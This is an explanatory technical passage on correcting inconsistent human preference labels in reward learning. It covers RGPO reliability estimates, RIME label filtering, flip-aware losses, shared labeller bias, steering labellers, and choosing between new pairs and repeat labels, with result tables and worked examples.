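A filter based on agreement treats every vote equally. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) instead estimates how reliable each labeller is. Its method, RGPO, assumes that every pair has a true answer (first, second or tie), which determines each labeller's chances of giving each answer. RGPO estimates the true answers from the votes, uses them to recalculate each labeller's chances, and repeats both steps until the estimates stabilise.

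As a simplified example, suppose Ana is right 90% of the time and two other people are right 60% of the time. Ana chooses clip A and the others choose B. If, beforehand, both clips were equally likely to be better, the odds in favour of A are (0.9/0.1) × (0.4/0.6)² = 4 to 1. The program would therefore choose A, although a majority vote would choose B.

RGPO drops pairs it classifies as ties and gives the others more weight when reliable labellers agree. The weighting is mild, so an evenly split pair that stays in the data still counts at least half as much as a unanimous one.

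Huang and colleagues tested the method on MultiPref and HelpSteer2, with two language models and three training algorithms. RGPO improved 32 of 36 scores, and 15 of those improvements were statistically significant. The table shows the results from training Llama 3 with DPO on MultiPref. The numbers are win rates against older versions of GPT-4 on two tests, AlpacaEval 2 (adjusted for length) and Arena-Hard.

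| Labels | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary combined votes | 35.6% | 43.7% |
| Same, without the pairs labellers felt least sure about | 36.1% | 45.2% |
| Weighting by agreement only | 35.8% | 42.5% |
| Reliability estimates only | 37.5% | 45.4% |
| Both (RGPO) | 38.3% | 46.6% |

Most of the gain came from the reliability estimates. Some may have come from removing more pairs, because RGPO called 29% of the MultiPref pairs ties, compared with 12% for ordinary voting. On Arena-Hard, removing the pairs that labellers felt least sure about produced about half the improvement without any reliability estimates.

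The largest gains were on HelpSteer2 with SimPO, an algorithm that had performed very poorly on those labels. Llama 3's Arena-Hard score rose from 6.1% to 26.1%, but it had been 36.9% before any preference training. HelpSteer2 also doesn't identify its labellers, so the researchers treated everyone whose rating appeared in the same position in the data as one person. These gains are therefore weak evidence that the method can find reliable labellers.

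RGPO needs several labels per pair and many labels per person. Most of the MultiPref labellers with very low reliability scores had labelled too few pairs for a stable estimate. Like removing inconsistent labellers, RGPO can also treat people as careless when they are applying an unusual standard.

### How RIME finds suspect labels

Most robot datasets have only one label per pair, so researchers cannot compare votes. *RIME* instead looks for labels that conflict with what the reward model has learned from the others. Neural networks tend to learn general patterns before they memorize exceptions, so a label that the model still finds very surprising may be wrong. The algorithm works as follows:

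1. As in PEBBLE, the agent first earns a reward for exploring unfamiliar situations. The program trains the reward model to predict this reward, so that the model does not start from random values.
2. Once labels arrive, the program calculates the loss for each one, −ln P, where P is the chance that the reward model gives to the recorded answer.
3. It keeps labels whose loss is below a lower threshold.
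4. It reverses labels whose loss is above 6.9, which means that the model gave the recorded answer less than one chance in 1,000.
5. It leaves out labels between the two thresholds.
6. It trains the reward model on the kept and reversed labels, then sorts all the labels again at the next update.

To derive the lower threshold, suppose the loss on correct labels is never more than ρ. The model then gives every correct answer a probability of at least exp(−ρ), so a wrong answer gets at most 1 − exp(−ρ). The loss on a wrong label is therefore at least −ln(1 − exp(−ρ)), or approximately −ln ρ + ρ/2.

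If ρ is 0.1, for example, wrong labels have a loss of at least 2.35. The program estimates ρ from the labels it accepted at the previous update, and adds a margin that depends on how much the losses vary. The margin, which shrinks during training, prevents the program from rejecting correct labels just because the agent has started doing something new.

The calculation assumes that the reward model is confident about every correct label, but it cannot be confident about close pairs. If the model gives both answers a 50% chance, the loss is 0.69 whichever answer the label prefers, so RIME would keep a wrong label in this example. RIME is therefore better at removing errors on clear pairs. Those errors also have the largest effect on the reward model.

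In tests, the researchers reversed between 10% and 30% of an oracle's labels. The table shows results averaged over five error rates, with ten runs at each. The first three rows show returns and the others show success rates.

| Task | PEBBLE | RIME |
|---|---|---|
| Walker | 692 | 838 |
| Cheetah (running) | 605 | 602 |
| Quadruped | 209 | 416 |
| Press a button | 50% | 86% |
| Sweep an object into a hole | 19% | 52% |
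| Hammer | 26% | 42% |

Dropping the labels with the largest losses, a simpler method than RIME, did nearly as well on some tasks. When 30% of labels were wrong, it raised PEBBLE's success at pressing a button from 22% to 74%, compared with 80% for RIME. It nearly matched RIME on Quadruped but did much worse on Walker and Hammer. The researchers had set it to drop up to 30% of the labels, which matched the true error rate, but that rate would be unknown in a real project.

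RIME also did much better than PEBBLE with 100 labels from the five students who compared backflips, and learned to do several backflips in a row. If the nearly 40% of labels that differed from the programmed reward had been random errors, the 100 labels would have contained about as much information as four clean ones. RIME's success therefore suggests that many of the differences were on close pairs or reflected another reasonable idea of a good backflip.

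### A separate error rate for each pair

Xu and colleagues keep every label but reduce the influence of doubtful ones. Their loss for a label is

−ln[(1 − ε)P + ε(1 − P)],

where P is again the chance of the recorded answer and ε is the estimated chance that something reversed the label. This is the formula for random flips with a different ε for each pair. A small model estimates ε from features of the two replies, such as their length.

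The table shows how strongly a label affects the reward gap. A negative number means the label pushes the model towards the other reply.

| Chance of the recorded answer | Ordinary loss | ε = 30% | ε = 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.10 | 0.05 | −0.21 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.20 | −0.30 |
| 5% | 0.95 | 0.06 | −0.04 |

With an ε of 30%, the most surprising label has only slightly more effect than one the model already predicted. At 50% a label has no effect, and above 50% the program treats it as evidence for the opposite answer.

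In the chatbot experiment where flipped labels had ruined DPO on HH_Golden, this loss prevented most of the damage. With 40% of labels flipped, the chatbot won 79% of comparisons against the model before preference training, compared with 27% for plain DPO and 54% for the best alternative. On UltraFeedback, the win rate with 40% of labels flipped rose only from 64% to 70%, but the share of test replies ranked correctly rose from 52% to 71%. The method also improved results for two larger models, and training took about as long as with DPO.

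These errors were unusually easy to predict because the training method estimated flipped labels with the same type of formula that had created them. Xu and colleagues made the test harder by limiting the method to the length of the replies, but human mistakes may not follow such a formula.

The method also has a problem that more data of the same kind cannot solve. The loss stays the same if P becomes 1 − P and ε becomes 1 − ε, so "the first reply is better and few labels are wrong" can fit the data exactly as well as "the second reply is better and most labels are wrong". The proof that the method recovers the right preferences assumes correct error rates, and the proof that it learns the error rates assumes correct preferences. In practice, the researchers rely on a good starting point, training the error model first and then alternating between the two models. Without this initial stage,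 accuracy on HH_Golden with 20% flips fell from 96–99% to 77–85%.

### When labellers make the same mistake

RGPO, RIME and the flip-aware loss all treat the common pattern in the labels as correct and exceptions to it as suspect. If labellers share a bias, the exceptions may be the correct labels. In the earlier example, an AI labeller mistakes a hidden drawer for an open one and is wrong on 18 of 20 such pairs. Once the reward model has learned to favour hidden drawers, RIME may drop or even reverse the two correct labels because they conflict with the model's predictions. With several labellers, RGPO could give the lowest reliability score to the only person who noticed the mistake.

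Correcting a shared bias requires information from outside the labels. *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback* (2024) changes the Bradley-Terry model to account for how well a labeller's answers are likely to match their real preferences. For example, someone who cannot check the facts in a reply may choose the one that sounds more confident. In a test where labellers were likely to be unreliable, the adjusted model gave more weight to factual accuracy than existing methods did. The method still requires someone to work out what the labellers can judge.

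### Showing, teaching and asking

Researchers can also try to collect labels that fit their formula, instead of correcting them afterwards. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried to get people to compare clips by either partial return or regret. They used the delivery game from Knox and colleagues' study and taught every participant its rewards.

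In one experiment, people saw the partial return or regret of each clip while they compared the clips. Real projects can't do this because the reward is unknown, but the experiment shows how far people can be influenced. In the second, the researchers taught people to calculate one of the two quantities, gave them feedback on 12 practice pairs and asked them to choose by that quantity. In the third, the researchers changed only the question. The usual version was "Which path do you prefer?" For partial return, they asked which path had better immediate outcomes, and for regret, which path reflected better decision-making.

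The table shows how many labels matched the intended formula. Each cell gives the share without the change, then with it.

| Change | People per group | Partial return | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showing the quantity | 39–43 | 49% → 75% | 56% → 76% |
| Teaching it | 10 | 54% → 76% | 69% → 75% |
| Teaching it, then labelling a different game | 10 | 60% → 86% | 73% → 73% |
| Changing the question | 9 | 55% → 65% | 70% → 69% |

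Showing and teaching worked for both partial return and regret. Changing the question worked only for partial return, perhaps because people already tended to judge by regret. The groups in the later experiments were very small. The researchers' statistical tests also compared individual answers rather than people, and each person gave about 50 answers, so the results probably look more certain than they are.

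The effect of teaching people about regret did not carry over to a new game. People taught regret found it harder to concentrate than those taught partial return, and rated their ability to judge the quantity lower (4.6 against 6.0 out of 7). The researchers suspect that learning regret and then a second game was too tiring.

Labels that fit the formula better did not always produce a better reward function. People who had learned to use partial return gave labels more consistent with it, but programs using the partial-return formula still often failed to find a good policy. The data had too few clips in which a run ended early, so the labels were not enough to determine whether each move earned or cost money. Adding 50 computed labels for such clips helped considerably. Changing the question led to good policies more often for both formulas.

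### Helping people see what happened

People can also misjudge a clip because they overlook something in it. The viewing aids that Lyu and colleagues tested on videos of a robot arm are meant to prevent this. Their system, FARPLS, uses measurements of each recording, such as speed, path length and distance from the edge of the table, to choose which charts and replay moments to show. It also starts with pairs that differ in many ways, so people see the range of possible behaviour before settling on their criteria.

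Of the 21 people without these aids, 18 overlooked the robot's power use, 14 overlooked the force of its contacts, and 8 overlooked the can's orientation. People with the aids found the work less boring and not significantly more demanding.

If people changed their answers only because of independent random errors, the repeat rates of 79% and 89% imply they made mistakes on 12% of pairs without the aids and 6% with them. Each label would then contain about 34% more information, but because labelling took 39% longer, an hour of work would produce roughly the same amount of information either way. The aids would help more if they also corrected mistakes that people make every time, which repeated answers do not reveal. Lyu and colleagues did not train a reward model on the labels, so the effect on a robot is unknown.

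### Does teaching a standard change what the labels measure?

One objection to such methods is that they replace people's preferences with the researchers' own. A person who has learned to choose the clip with the higher score so far may only be showing that they can follow a rule. Similarly, a chart of power use may lead someone to consider a feature they would otherwise have ignored.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues reply that they try to change only how people turn their values into an answer, not the values themselves. Someone who dislikes crashes can say which clip contains more crashes or which driver made worse decisions, and both answers provide information about that dislike. They also considered whether the training had merely taught people more about the game's rewards. If it had, they argue, the same group's labels should have fitted both formulas best. Instead, in the three main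 experiments, each formula best fitted the labels of the group steered towards it. Everyone included in the results had also passed a test on the rules.

This reply is convincing for the delivery game, where the researchers chose the rewards and could check the answers against them. It is less convincing when people bring their own values to a task, because nobody can check whether the instructions also changed those values. People taught to use partial return also only moderately agreed with the rule (4.2 out of 7, compared with 6.3 for regret). Their labels may be useful to a program that treats them as judgements of partial return, but misleading as a record of which clip they liked better.

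Leaving the question vague does not avoid the problem, because people asked which path they prefer still have to choose a standard, and they may choose different ones. A safer approach is to explain how to compare the clips without saying which outcomes are good, and to keep the exact wording with the data. The Walker instructions of Christiano and colleagues did specify which outcomes were good, putting movement to the right first, so the labels mostly reflect what the person who wrote the instructions wanted.

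### New pairs or second opinions?

A project with a fixed labelling budget has to decide whether to label more pairs or to label the same pairs more than once. Accurately estimating how people would vote on a single pair is very expensive. Lin and colleagues calculate that when between 30% and 70% of people prefer one item, it takes 28 to 97 labels to estimate that share to within ten percentage points.

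Suppose a project can pay for 600 labels, and each labeller makes random mistakes 20% of the time. The last column estimates how many error-free labels the data would be equivalent to. It is the number of pairs multiplied by (1 − 2e)², where e is the error rate of the majority label.

| Labels per pair | Number of pairs | Majority correct | Worth in error-free labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 600 | 80% | 216 |
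| 3 | 200 | 90% | 125 |
| 5 | 120 | 94% | 94 |

Labelling each pair once gives the most information, even though a fifth of the labels are wrong. Training on all three votes instead of the majority would avoid most of the information loss from repeated labelling, but 200 pairs still cover less behaviour than 600. With 30% of labels wrong, doubling the number of labelled pairs raised RIME's return on Walker from 493 to 741 and its success rate at pressing a button from 39% to 80%.

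The answer can change when new pairs are expensive, as they may be with a real robot. In this example, three votes per pair become the better choice once producing a pair costs more than about 1.7 times as much as labelling it.

Some repeated labels are still worth buying, because the project needs them to estimate the error rate. It could label 500 pairs once and have a second person label 100 of them. If 20% of labels are wrong at random, the two people should agree on about 68 of the 100. Allowing for chance, that result would imply an error rate between about 13% and 29%, which is precise enough to show whether the labels are fairly good or very poor. Comparing the two sets of labels would not reveal mistakes that both people make, so some of the 100 second labels should come from an expert with time to study the clips.
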